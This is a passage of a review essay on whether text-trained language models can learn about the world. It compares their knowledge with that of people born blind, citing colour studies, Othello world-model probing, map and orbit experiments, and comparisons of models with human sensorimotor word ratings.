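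One visual pathway represents several possible ways to handle an object at once, such as reaching or grasping, and other regions help select among them. A monkey can climb a branch but a cow can't, so these circuits represent what the animal can do as much as what is there. Exploration depends partly on the chemical noradrenaline, which raises alertness and speeds up learning when there is likely to be something to learn. Another system anticipates the body's needs and acts before they become urgent, which also gives the animal a measure of good and bad without a designer having to add one.

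The remaining circuits distinguish the sensations an animal causes itself from those caused by the outside world. When an animal moves, its brain sends a copy of the command, or of the expected result, to the sensory areas, which use it to cancel the sensations the movement produces. This is close to what Ortega and colleagues recommended for artificial agents, which can otherwise mistake their own actions for evidence.

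Pezzulo and colleagues conclude from this that people first learn how the world behaves and then attach words to what they know. A child, for example, handles breakable things before learning the word "fragile". Engineers build many robot systems in the opposite order, starting with a language model and then adding vision and movement.

There is little doubt that action came before language in humans, since animals navigated long before anyone spoke and babies grasp objects before they talk. The claim that abstract thought reuses the navigation system is less certain. Similar signals in two tasks suggest a shared method of coding, but they don't show that people must move through space before they can reason about popularity. Some of the evidence also suggests that action is less central than the review's theme implies. Grid-cell activity and spontaneous sequences in the hippocampus can appear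 before an animal has explored anything, and Pezzulo and colleagues accept that experience then adjusts a system that is largely in place. In the worm *C. elegans*, which has fewer than 400 neurons, most neural activity reflects the worm's repertoire of movements rather than its surroundings.

Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that a machine must learn in the same order. They don't know which features of animal learning are essential and which are accidents of evolution, or whether mostly passive training will run into a limit. They think active and passive learners might arrive at similar representations of some subjects, such as space. They suggest that robots raised among people could come to share human values more naturally, but this is a proposal for research, and the circuits they describe support it only indirectly.

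### How good is the evidence for predictive coding?

Alexander's comparison of brains with language models rests on predictive coding. There is strong evidence that brains make predictions, since Kamin's blocking, Schultz's recordings of dopamine neurons and the cancelling of self-caused sensations are hard to explain without predictions of some kind. But dopamine neurons mainly signal errors about reward, and the cancelling circuits deal with the effects of an animal's own movements, so neither shows that the whole brain follows one rule or that brains learn most of what they know by predicting the senses.

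Predictive coding in the stricter sense is a theory of how areas of the brain communicate. Higher areas send predictions to lower areas, which send back only the part of the input that the predictions missed. In 1999 Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard built a computer model on this principle and trained it on natural images. Some of its units responded much less to a long line than to a short one, as certain cells in the visual cortex do. In the model this happened because a long line is easier to predict from its surroundings. The result showed that the theory could account for a known fact about vision, but it did not show that the brain works this way.

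Later, researchers looked for the errors directly. Georg Keller and colleagues (2012) had mice run on a treadmill while a virtual scene moved past at a matching speed. When the scene suddenly stopped, some cells in the visual cortex responded strongly, as they should if they compare what the mouse sees with what its running leads it to expect. In 2017, Keller's laboratory raised mice whose only visual experience came from such a virtual world. For some mice the scene followed their running, and for others it moved independently, much as in the kitten carousel. Responses to a sudden stop depended strongly on whether the mouse had been raised with a scene that followed its running.

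Tomaso Muzzu and Aman Saleem argued in 2021 that the cells' ordinary preferences for particular visual features could explain such responses instead. The common finding that cells respond less to expected sights also has another possible explanation, because expected sights are often repeated ones and cells respond less to repetition anyway. Pezzulo and colleagues, who favour this family of theories, describe it as prominent rather than established.

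Alexander can fairly say that brains learn partly by correcting predictions, but he goes further than the evidence when he treats predicting the next sensation as the brain's counterpart of next-token prediction. Rats and monkeys also learn from rewards and from other animals, and inherited expectations help them learn. His main argument doesn't depend on the comparison with next-token prediction, because his example of evolution and arithmetic works without any theory of how brains learn.

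## What people born blind know about colour and sight

Unlike the rats, kittens and chicks in these experiments, people can learn from words, and colour is a good test of how much words can convey. Someone blind from birth can feel a banana's shape and smell that it is ripe, but cannot feel, smell or hear its colour. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that no explanation could make such a person understand colour. He thought a blind person might learn to call marigolds yellow but wrongly believe that the word referred to their texture.

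### How far the comparison with text goes

Xie and Alanwar's review compares a text-trained model to a person born blind, since both learn from language what animals look like. The comparison works well for colour but less well for almost everything else, because a blind person has touched dogs, heard traffic and walked round furniture, and can ask questions and act on the answers. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, as its title suggests, treats touch as partly making up for missing sight. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people described objects using silent gestures. Blind people gestured less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too large or distant to handle, but equally often for things people hold, such as a banana, which they might mime peeling.

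A person also learns from far less language than a large language model does. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is at least a thousand times less than the model. So if blind people know something about colour, touch and conversation may have helped them make sense of the words. If they don't know something, a model could still have learned it from the much larger amount of text.

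Locke's guess about the marigold was wrong. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind four-year-old called Kelli, who understood that people can look without seeing, that physical things have colours but thoughts don't, and that only eyes can detect colour. Blind adults know that staring lasts longer than peeking, and that orange is more like red than like blue. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early in life even share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

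### Sorting animals by name

Marina Bedny's laboratory at Johns Hopkins University has studied how blind people acquire such knowledge. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Kim, Elli and Bedny compared 20 adults born blind with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and with a further sighted group tested online. Participants read animal names in Braille or print, without pictures. They ranked some animals by size and height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

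On average, the two groups ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones put elephants above rhinos. But the blind participants made fewer distinctions between similar animals, and only the sighted group consistently ranked bears above cows.

The researchers calculated how often each group had put each pair of animals in the same pile, then correlated the two sets of figures. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and 0 that the rankings were unrelated. The correlation was 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made a pile of white animals, such as polar bears, sheep and swans, and another of pink ones, such as pigs and flamingos. The blind group's colour piles showed no such pattern.

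Kim and colleagues used these results to test whether blind people mainly remember what sighted people tell them. If so, the groups should disagree most about whatever is hardest to put into words. The researchers measured this from the labels that sighted people gave their piles, using

D = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

where N is the total number of words people used and nᵢ is how many times they used word i. D is the chance that two words picked at random from the answers are the same. If eight people say "grey" and two say "silver", D is (56 + 2)/90, or 0.64. On average it was 0.47 for colour, 0.17 for texture and 0.11 for shape. Colour was therefore the easiest property to describe and the one on which the groups agreed least, while shape was the hardest to describe and the one on which they agreed most.

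Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has wings and feathers. Colour is harder to infer this way, because a swan is the same colour as a polar bear but a different colour from a crow.

The blind participants' mistakes support this explanation. Half said that hippos have fur and 30 per cent said that elephants do, which would be true of most land mammals. But blind participants were no more likely than sighted ones to say that a bird has fur. In another task, participants chose which of three animals, a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe, differed most in shape from the other two. Sixty-five per cent of sighted people chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs. Sixty-three per cent of blind people chose the giraffe, the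 only one that isn't a bird.

The argument from colour is weaker, because a property can be easy to describe and still seldom come up in conversation. People have little reason to mention that a polar bear is white when everyone listening can see it or already knows. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made an objection of this kind in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, based on an analysis of film subtitles. If sighted people rarely state an animal's colour, blind people's ignorance of it doesn't show that they learn little from descriptions. But this objection doesn't explain the belief that hippos have fur, which the participants are unlikely to have heard from anyone.

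### Bananas, stop signs and invented gems

Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) later asked 20 people born blind and 19 sighted people for the common colours of 54 objects, in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*. Barratt (2021) reports in a summary of the study, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*, that only half of the blind participants said bananas were yellow, compared with nearly all the sighted ones.

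The researchers also asked how likely it was that two objects of the same kind, picked at random, would have the same colour. Both groups thought this likely for natural things such as strawberries, and for manufactured things whose colour has a purpose, such as stop signs. They thought it less likely for objects such as cars and books. Both groups also thought two people were more likely to do the same thing with a manufactured object than with a natural one, so they weren't just assuming that natural things are alike in every way.

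For familiar objects, blind people made a slightly smaller distinction than sighted people between natural things and manufactured ones whose colour has no purpose. To rule out memory, the researchers then described an imaginary island with objects nobody had heard of, including a green gem that its people used for power and a yellow device for spraying chemicals in the home. Participants judged whether the next object of the same kind would have the same colour. The pattern was the same as before, with no reliable difference between the groups.

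Participants also explained why things have the colours they do. For natural things, about a third of each group said they just are that way, and a similar share described a process such as photosynthesis. For objects whose colour has a purpose, about half of each group mentioned convention and a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

Bedny says in the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021) that talking to people conveys a deeper understanding of colour better than it conveys arbitrary facts about it. The results are closer to the opposite of what Locke would have expected, which was that blind people would know isolated facts, such as that bananas are yellow, without any deeper understanding. Blind people do remember some arbitrary facts, and most know that school buses are yellow, even though knowing what a bus is for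 might suggest a bright colour but not which one.

### Blind people and GPT-4 on the same task

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a version of GPT-4 how many colours each of 60 manufactured objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs of similar shape, and having many colours would help only one object in each pair serve its purpose. For example, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with painkillers.

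Blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefited from them, and the increase was similar for all three. The number of colours people gave each object correlated with other people's ratings of how useful colour was to it, at 0.82 for blind people and 0.84 for sighted people. The table shows how closely the answers matched, both across all 60 objects and in the differences within pairs.

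| Comparison | All objects | Differences within pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two sighted groups | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Blind and sighted people | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Blind people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Sighted people and GPT-4 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The first column averages the correlations of individual participants, while the second uses group averages, so the two columns aren't directly comparable. With only 30 pairs, the 95 per cent range runs from roughly −0.14 to 0.55 for the correlation of 0.23, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero, and from 0.31 to 0.79 for the correlation of 0.60. These ranges overlap a good deal, so the correlations are weak evidence that GPT-4 is more like blind people than like sighted people, as one might expect if both GPT-4 and blind people learn about colour from language.

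Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 learn about colour in partly different ways. They think blind people reason from what the maker of an object intended, and they leave open whether GPT-4 does the same or relies on its much larger memory for text. The model is better at arbitrary facts, such as that aardvarks are brown and axolotls are pink. The explanations don't establish how GPT-4 reasons. One blind participant said that fairy-tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. GPT-4 gave a similar reason for the book, but it began its answer about the manual with "Most I've seen", as a sighted person would.

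The comparison also has problems that more participants would not fix. Hauptman and colleagues describe their version of GPT-4 as trained only on text, but *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) classes GPT-4 among the models that also learned from images. GPT-4 had also been post-trained, so its answers don't show what text prediction alone would teach. Xu and colleagues compared several models with the general public's ratings of about 4,400 words. The models matched people least well on how much a word involves bodily movement. Blind people experience movement directly, so they should differ from a text-trained model in this respect.

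### Colour knowledge in the brain

In *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain*, Yanchao Bi's group in Beijing used brain imaging to compare sighted people with people blind from birth or soon after (Wang, Men and colleagues, 2020). Some regions supported knowledge of objects' colours only in sighted people, but one, the left dorsal anterior temporal lobe, near the front of the side of the brain, supported it in both groups. Lu, Wang and Bi (2023), in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind*, name the posterior fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, as one of the regions that supported this knowledge only in sighted people, and say that its role depends on having seen colours.

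*Dual coding of knowledge in the human brain*, a review by Bi, concludes that people store knowledge in two forms, one derived from the senses and the other from language. A sighted person would then know that roses are red in both forms, and a blind person only in the form derived from language. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* describes another imaging study with a similar result. Brain activity reflected similarities between colours in visual areas in sighted people and in language-related areas in blind people.

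Knowledge derived from language distinguishes between things that blind people can't perceive. In *Neural representation of visual concepts in people born blind*, Striem-Amit, Wang and colleagues (2018) found that blind people's brains responded differently to "rainbow" and "freedom". Blind people can't perceive either one, but only a rainbow is a thing in the sky.

How much sighted people rely on the sensory form is less clear. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, Bedny's group reports that blind people's brains have specialised responses to words for living things, and that there is little sign that even sighted people use perceptual codes for "visual" words. The two forms may also not be independent. *Object knowledge representation in the human visual cortex requires a connection with the language system* links even the knowledge stored in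 visual areas to language. The imaging results support the claim that a brain can hold knowledge of colour without ever receiving colour from the eyes, but they can't establish that a blind person can do everything with this knowledge that a sighted person can.

### Seeing a shape for the first time

In 1688 William Molyneux asked Locke whether a man born blind, who could tell a cube from a sphere by touch, would know which was which by sight if he became able to see. Both thought he would not. Richard Held, who had tested the kittens in the carousel, worked on this question with Pawan Sinha and others, and in 2011 they reported on five patients in India, aged 8 to 17, whom surgeons had treated for blindness present from birth.

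Within two days of treatment, each child examined an object made of shapes like large toy bricks and then tried to pick it out from a pair. The children were right 98 per cent of the time when they felt both the object and the pair, and 92 per cent when they saw both. But when they felt the object and then had to find it by sight, they were right only 58 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent they would get by guessing. The researchers later retested some of the children, who did much better, in one case after only five days.

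The philosopher John Schwenkler objected that the children could have matched two seen objects by comparing patches of light and dark, without yet seeing either as a solid shape. In that case, they would have failed the first test because their vision was still poor, not because they couldn't connect a seen shape to a felt one. The result still shows that someone who knows an object thoroughly through one sense may not recognise it at once through another.

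Held and his colleagues did not test whether the children could match colours to their names. Someone who had learned about colour only from language would probably fail that test too when they first gained sight, because you can know that orange lies between red and yellow without knowing what any of them looks like. But this knowledge could help them learn to recognise colours more quickly. They could identify green by looking at a lawn, then use the similarities they already knew between colours to help identify others.

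### Knowing about colour and recognising it

*Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, gives the example of someone blind from birth matching a shirt to a pair of trousers. This person may know that navy goes well with grey, that the two are easy to confuse in poor light, and that a bright orange shirt would look odd at a funeral. These are relational facts, which connect colours with one another and with objects, causes and customs. The person may still need to ask which shirt is navy, because they lack recognition, the ability to tell from the shirt itself what colour it is.

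A blind person can recognise a shirt's colour by holding a colour detector against it and hearing the device announce the colour. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether someone who has never seen colour is missing a fact about it. In 1982 Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room, and argued that she learns something new when she first sees red. David Lewis replied that she gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but no new fact. Even if Jackson is right, the fact she lacked is what it is like to see red, and a person can know that tomatoes are red without knowing that.

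So someone who can't recognise a colour should still be able to treat a claim about it as fact and rely on it. Blind participants did this when they used what they knew about the purposes of colour to predict the colours of objects on the imaginary island that they had never heard of. A blind person who wears a pale coat to walk along a road at night also relies on a belief about colour, and that belief may keep them safe.

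There is some evidence against this. In a study of fruit and vegetables by Andrew Connolly and colleagues, most blind participants could name the colours accurately, but *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* points out that they didn't use colour when they sorted the items into groups. A language model that repeats a planted fact but never uses it would fail the tests for belief described earlier. However, the participants may have thought colour was unimportant, since fruit can be sorted well by taste or shape. A fairer test would use a question that depends on colour, such as which fruit is easiest to spot among green leaves.

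Recognising things by sight matters more for finding mistakes. A blind person can notice when two people disagree about the colour of a hippo, but if everyone repeats the same error, only someone who looks at a hippo or points an instrument at it will find out. Sighted people can therefore check a claim without relying on what others say, although looking can mislead them. In the study of animals, 55 per cent of blind participants said sharks have scales, as one would expect of a fish, while 75 per cent of sighted participants said they have skin. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

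## Tests of world knowledge inside text-trained models

A model trained on text alone is a purer test of what language can teach than a blind person is. Researchers can also read and overwrite the model's internal states, which they can't do with a person. They have done this most thoroughly with board games, because a game board is small enough to check completely.

### Reading an Othello board from a list of moves

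In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and one the player already has, and the trapped discs then change colour. A written game is a list of the squares played, such as "d3 c5 d6". The list does not record which colour is on each square, although the next legal moves depend on it.

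The original experiment, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), had four steps:

1. Researchers trained a small transformer to predict the next move in millions of games that a program had generated by picking legal moves at random. They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. After training, its first choice of move was illegal only about once in 10,000 times.
2. They recorded its activations during games and trained probes to read from them whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, the simplest kind, did badly, but slightly more complex ones were wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares.
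3. They edited the activations until the probe read a different colour on one square, and let the network continue.
4. They compared its new predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

Suppose Black opens a game of Othello with d3, which turns the white disc on d4 black. White can then reply at c3, c5 or e3. Now suppose we edit the network's activations so that they represent d4 as white again. On that board, a white disc on c3 would trap nothing, so c3 becomes illegal, while d2, d6 and f4 become legal. A network that works out legal moves from an internal record of the board should drop c3 and add the other three, whereas one that had only learned which moves tend to follow d3 would keep predicting c3.

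In the experiment, the predictions differed from the altered board's legal moves by an average of 2.7 moves before editing and 0.1 after. Editing also worked for boards that no legal game could produce, like the one in this example, so memories of similar games can't explain the result.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues explained why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, not whether it is black or white. The same code therefore stands for black on one move and white on the next, so a linear probe can't read colour from it. When they relabelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes worked, and they could then control the network's moves with simple vector arithmetic. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple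 Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a network with a single layer. One layer can hardly apply dozens of flips in sequence, so that network presumably works out the board state by some shortcut, without replaying the game.

All this early work used small networks of one design. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models of different designs on the task, including versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the board's layout and represented it in similar ways. Accuracy reached 99 per cent on a test that used no labelled examples.

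So a network that only predicts tokens can build a representation of a hidden state and use it. But the Othello games were a more reliable record than ordinary text. Every game in the random set was legal, every recorded move had happened, and the list of moves completely determines the board. In the lake example, this would be like learning from a weather log with no errors. The experiment didn't test what a network does when the people who write its text are mistaken or disagree.

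### Places, dates and colours

Evidence from full-sized language models is less clear-cut. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Meta's Llama 2 models and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' activations. For the largest model, the probe explained about 90 per cent of the variation in location. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures died and when books and songs came out.

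A probe can do well at this even if the model has no detailed map. A probe trained on Lyon and Marseille learns roughly where French cities are, so it can place Toulouse fairly well if the model's activations indicate only that Toulouse is French. When Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training, its estimates got worse but stayed much better than chance. Word counts already contain a rough map, which may also account for some of what the probe found.

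Results for colour were similar. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared language models' representations of colour words with a standard colour space, in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. The two arrangements matched much more closely than chance would predict, and the match was better for warm colours than for cool ones. Blind people also have this kind of knowledge of how colours relate to one another.

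These studies mostly showed that the models contained information about places, dates and colours. Researchers have since paid more attention to whether a model can use this information in new ways.

### Accurate predictions from an incoherent map

In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. Given a start and a destination, the models produced directions in which almost every turn was legal, and a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. These two results were enough, by the standards of the early Othello work, to show that the models had learned the map.

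The researchers then checked whether the models' predictions were consistent with one another. If two routes lead to the same intersection, for example, the same turns should be possible afterwards. The models often failed this test. When the researchers reconstructed the street map that the models' directions implied, it contained streets that don't exist, some running over others. Closing 1 per cent of the streets cut the share of successful journeys from nearly 100 per cent to about 67 per cent. Models trained on random routes did better than models trained on the shortest routes, probably because random routes cover more of what can happen at each intersection, but even they didn't recover the true map.

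Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied how a network applies what it learned to a new task. Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict the planets' positions from the shapes of their orbits. Isaac Newton explained those shapes by a force that pulls each planet towards the sun and weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also apply to many things besides planets.

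Researchers simulated planets moving under Newton's laws, wrote each solar system as a sequence of coordinates and trained a transformer to continue the sequence. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it briefly on a small set of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point. Those examples should have been enough if it had been using something like Newton's laws, but its force predictions were inaccurate. The formula that best fitted them made no physical sense, and different sets of solar systems gave different formulas, so the network seemed to be using separate rules of thumb.

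For settings with a definite list of states, such as Othello boards, Vafa and colleagues turned this idea into two scores. They give each board a random label of 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled games, record the labels it gives to other games, and repeat this with new random labels. The scores are

respecting state = how often two games that reach the same board get the same label

distinguishing state = 1 − how often two games that reach different boards get the same label

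If two games reach the same board by different routes and the network gives them the same label in 60 of 100 runs, the first score is 0.6. This is low because the network treated one position as two in the other 40 runs. If two different boards get the same label in 90 of 100 runs, the second score is 0.1, because the network mostly merged them. A network that gave every game the same label would score 1 on the first measure and 0 on the second, so both measures are needed.

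The Othello networks generalised from the set of legal next moves more than from the board. If two different boards allowed the same moves, the network tended to label them alike. This is consistent with the editing experiments, in which the network used its record of the board for the one task it had learned. But the networks did not apply that record to a new question, so they did not treat the board as factual. Networks with higher scores also did better at new tasks that depended on the board.

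The planets are a slightly unfair test, because a light planet follows nearly the same path whatever its mass, so its coordinates contain little information about the strength of the force on it. This can't explain the whole failure, since the path does show that the pull is towards the sun and is stronger closer to it. The researchers also left out the pull of the planets on one another, so the network needed only something like Kepler's rules to predict the orbits.

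The network was trained to predict positions that followed from physical law, not to imitate human text, and it still didn't learn the law. The result therefore doesn't support Sutton. Predicting events can leave a system with the same patchwork of rules that critics attribute to text prediction. In both studies the learner was passive, and its training didn't require it to represent more than it needed for its predictions.

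### Comparing models with people, word by word

Researchers can compare a network with the exact state of a game or an orbit. Most words have no such state, so researchers compare models with people's reports. The largest such comparison is by Xu and colleagues, mentioned earlier in the discussion of blind people's knowledge.

Xu and colleagues used two existing collections of ratings, which shared 4,442 words. In the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words for qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they were. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a word's meaning through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini nearly the same instructions as the people, four times each. The models kept replying that they had no body,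 so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each word. The results should therefore be read as the models' ratings of people's experience, not of their own.

The researchers then compared the correlations between a model and individual people with the correlations between pairs of people. The table shows how often a model's agreement with people was not reliably lower than people's agreement with each other.

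| Kind of rating | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory, such as pleasantness or size | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory, such as smell or touch | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Motor, such as use of the hands or feet | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

GPT-4's average ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness but at 0.66 for use of the hands and arms. Only GPT-4 succeeded on any of the sensory and motor ratings, so the steep fall in the middle column is mainly due to the other three models.

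Xu and colleagues also compared how similar the words were to one another in people's ratings and in the models' ratings. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles once we also consider taste and appearance. For each kind of rating, the researchers calculated the distance between every pair of words, once from a person's ratings and once from a model's, and correlated the two lists of distances. For the GPT models, the correlation was only about 0.02 lower for sensory ratings than for non-sensory ones, but about 0.21 lower for motor ratings. For the Google models, it was between 0.2 and 0.25 lower for both. On average, the correlation therefore declined from non-sensory to sensory to motor ratings, but the size of each drop depended on the company.

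People may write less about which muscles they use than about what they see. Or one may have to move in order to represent movement properly. Xu and colleagues mention both explanations, but their data can't distinguish between them.

### Did the images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, matched people better than GPT-3.5 and PaLM, which had learned only from text. The improvement was larger for qualities that people rated as strongly linked to vision. The strength of that link accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

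Images may not explain GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, because GPT-4 was also a later and generally more capable model, and OpenAI has published few details of how it trained either one. The larger gains on visual qualities are only weak evidence for the effect of images, because those qualities also had more room to improve. GPT-3.5's ratings of pleasantness already correlated with people's at 0.90, and GPT-4 raised this to 0.93, whereas the correlation for concreteness rose from 0.71 to 0.93. A model that made better use of text could show the same pattern. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't isolate the effect of images. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, which learned from text alone, later performed about as well as GPT-4, and this weakens the case that images made the difference.

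The models are also old. Xu and colleagues collected the GPT ratings in May and June 2023, and OpenAI and Google have since replaced all four models several times. But newer models do not always do better on this task. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model that accepts images. They found a correlation of −0.08 between its ratings of how visual each word is and people's ratings, and a correlation of only 0.19 between its overall arrangement of the words and people's.

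Wu and colleagues then trained the model on people's ratings of about 2,400 English words, which raised that figure to 0.72. When they trained it on Dutch ratings instead, the English figure rose to 0.58. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the match on movement also improved, from 0.11 to 0.35. This suggests that the model already held much of the relevant information and had to learn how to express it on a scale. But the ratings came from people with bodies, so the training was also a form of testimony. Its benefits were narrow, because a version trained on questions and answers improved little at giving ratings.

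Text contains information about the senses. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected similar ratings from 378 Mandarin speakers and tried to predict them from word representations derived only from language. A simple regression's predictions had an average correlation of 0.62 with the ratings, and were better for sight and hearing than for taste and smell.

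### What models mention when nobody asks

Rating a word for emotion is different from thinking of emotion when the word comes up. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, on both. They focused on abstract words, which have no object to point at. A person who hears "art" might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert.

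In their first experiment, each model listed four properties or situations it associated with each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensation and movement, inner states and emotion, social life, and associations with other words. For each category, the researchers correlated how often the model used it for each noun with how often people did, then averaged the four correlations. The best model reached 0.37, while the researchers estimated that two separate groups of people would reach about 0.97.

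All the models relied more on word associations than people did and mentioned inner states less. They also resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

People had originally done this task in German, so translation may account for part of the gap. But a second experiment, with 236 other abstract words and different categories, gave nearly the same result (0.33 for the best models and 0.91 for people). The researchers had used a model to sort the answers, and when they sorted those of three leading models by hand, the results changed little.

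The models did much better when the researchers asked them directly. The best model's ratings of 751 nouns for 14 qualities, including colour, emotion and morality, correlated with people's ratings at 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.89. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Chlapanis and colleagues also found internal features in Google's Gemma models that tracked some of these qualities. Strengthening one of these features made a model mention properties of that kind more often.

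The models hold much of the information but don't mention it as people do, much as some blind people knew the colours of fruit but didn't sort by them. The task may partly explain this. Companies train chat models to be clear and informative, which may be why a model answers "justice" with "law" and "fairness". Chlapanis and colleagues' results are better evidence of how today's models respond than of the limits of text prediction, particularly as several of the leading models had also learned from images.

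### The case for human-like concepts from text alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues at Fudan University (2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about a model trained only on text in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*. They gave LLaMA3-70B descriptions such as "a round, glowing object that hangs in the night sky" and asked it for the word. It was right 80 per cent of the time with one worked example in the prompt, and 89 per cent with 24.

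The researchers also put a false example in the prompt, pairing the description with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other things, the model switched to the right word, even though the false example was still in the prompt. If the model had only been looking up the description in the prompt, it would have kept giving the meaningless label.

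The researchers then used the activations at the end of each description as the model's representation of the thing described. The similarity between these representations correlated at 0.78 with people's judgements of how similar the concepts were, compared with 0.46 for an older method based on which words tend to appear near each other. A more telling test used the choices of people who had been shown pictures of three objects and asked to pick the odd one out. The model's representations predicted the choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time, and people agree with each other only about two-thirds of the time.

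Xu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from language prediction without any grounding in the real world. Their evidence supports this well as a claim about how concepts relate to one another. It is also easier to interpret than the comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5, because nobody has to guess what images might have contributed. But relations between concepts are what text should convey best. Knowing that a hammer is more like an axe than like a pillow doesn't require knowing how a hammer feels in the hand, the kind of knowledge where the rating studies found the largest gaps. The two bodies of work agree more than their titles suggest. Text can convey most of a concept if the concept is mainly its relations to other concepts, but it leaves something out if the concept also includes sensations and movements.

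### Do text and image models converge?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that models trained only on text and models trained only on images are converging on the same representations as they grow. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. In their view, text and images are two kinds of shadow cast by one reality, and a sufficiently good model of either will recover that reality. If they are right, it matters much less whether a model learns from text or from images.

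Their evidence came from 1,024 pictures with captions from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that an image model represented most similarly, and the ten other captions that a language model represented as most similar to that picture's caption. If three of those ten pictures belong to those ten captions, the item scores 0.3. A pair of models is scored by its average across all items. More capable language models had higher scores. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) also reported that the similarities between the two kinds of model reflect subtle distinctions that people make.

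Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the test was too easy. A set of only 1,024 items may contain few vehicles besides the car in a given photograph, so both models pick the same neighbours for it. With millions of items, the image model can find a car in the same pose while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices differ even though both are sensible.

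When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million, the score for one text–image pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of the same kind, two language models or two image models, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in similar tests, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the drop. The text–image score stayed stable only when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, to 1 per cent of all items. This means the two models place an item in the same broad region but differ in which items they place closest to it within that region.

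More detailed captions did not close this gap. Koepke and colleagues found that the language models' agreement with the image models stopped rising once captions reached 100 to 250 words. This agreement was 83 to 92 per cent of that between two image models on a measure dominated by broad differences, but only 51 to 58 per cent on one that covers the full ordering of similarities. Xie and Alanwar similarly report that language models keep people's category boundaries but lose finer distinctions. The blind participants' rankings of animals by size showed the same pattern.

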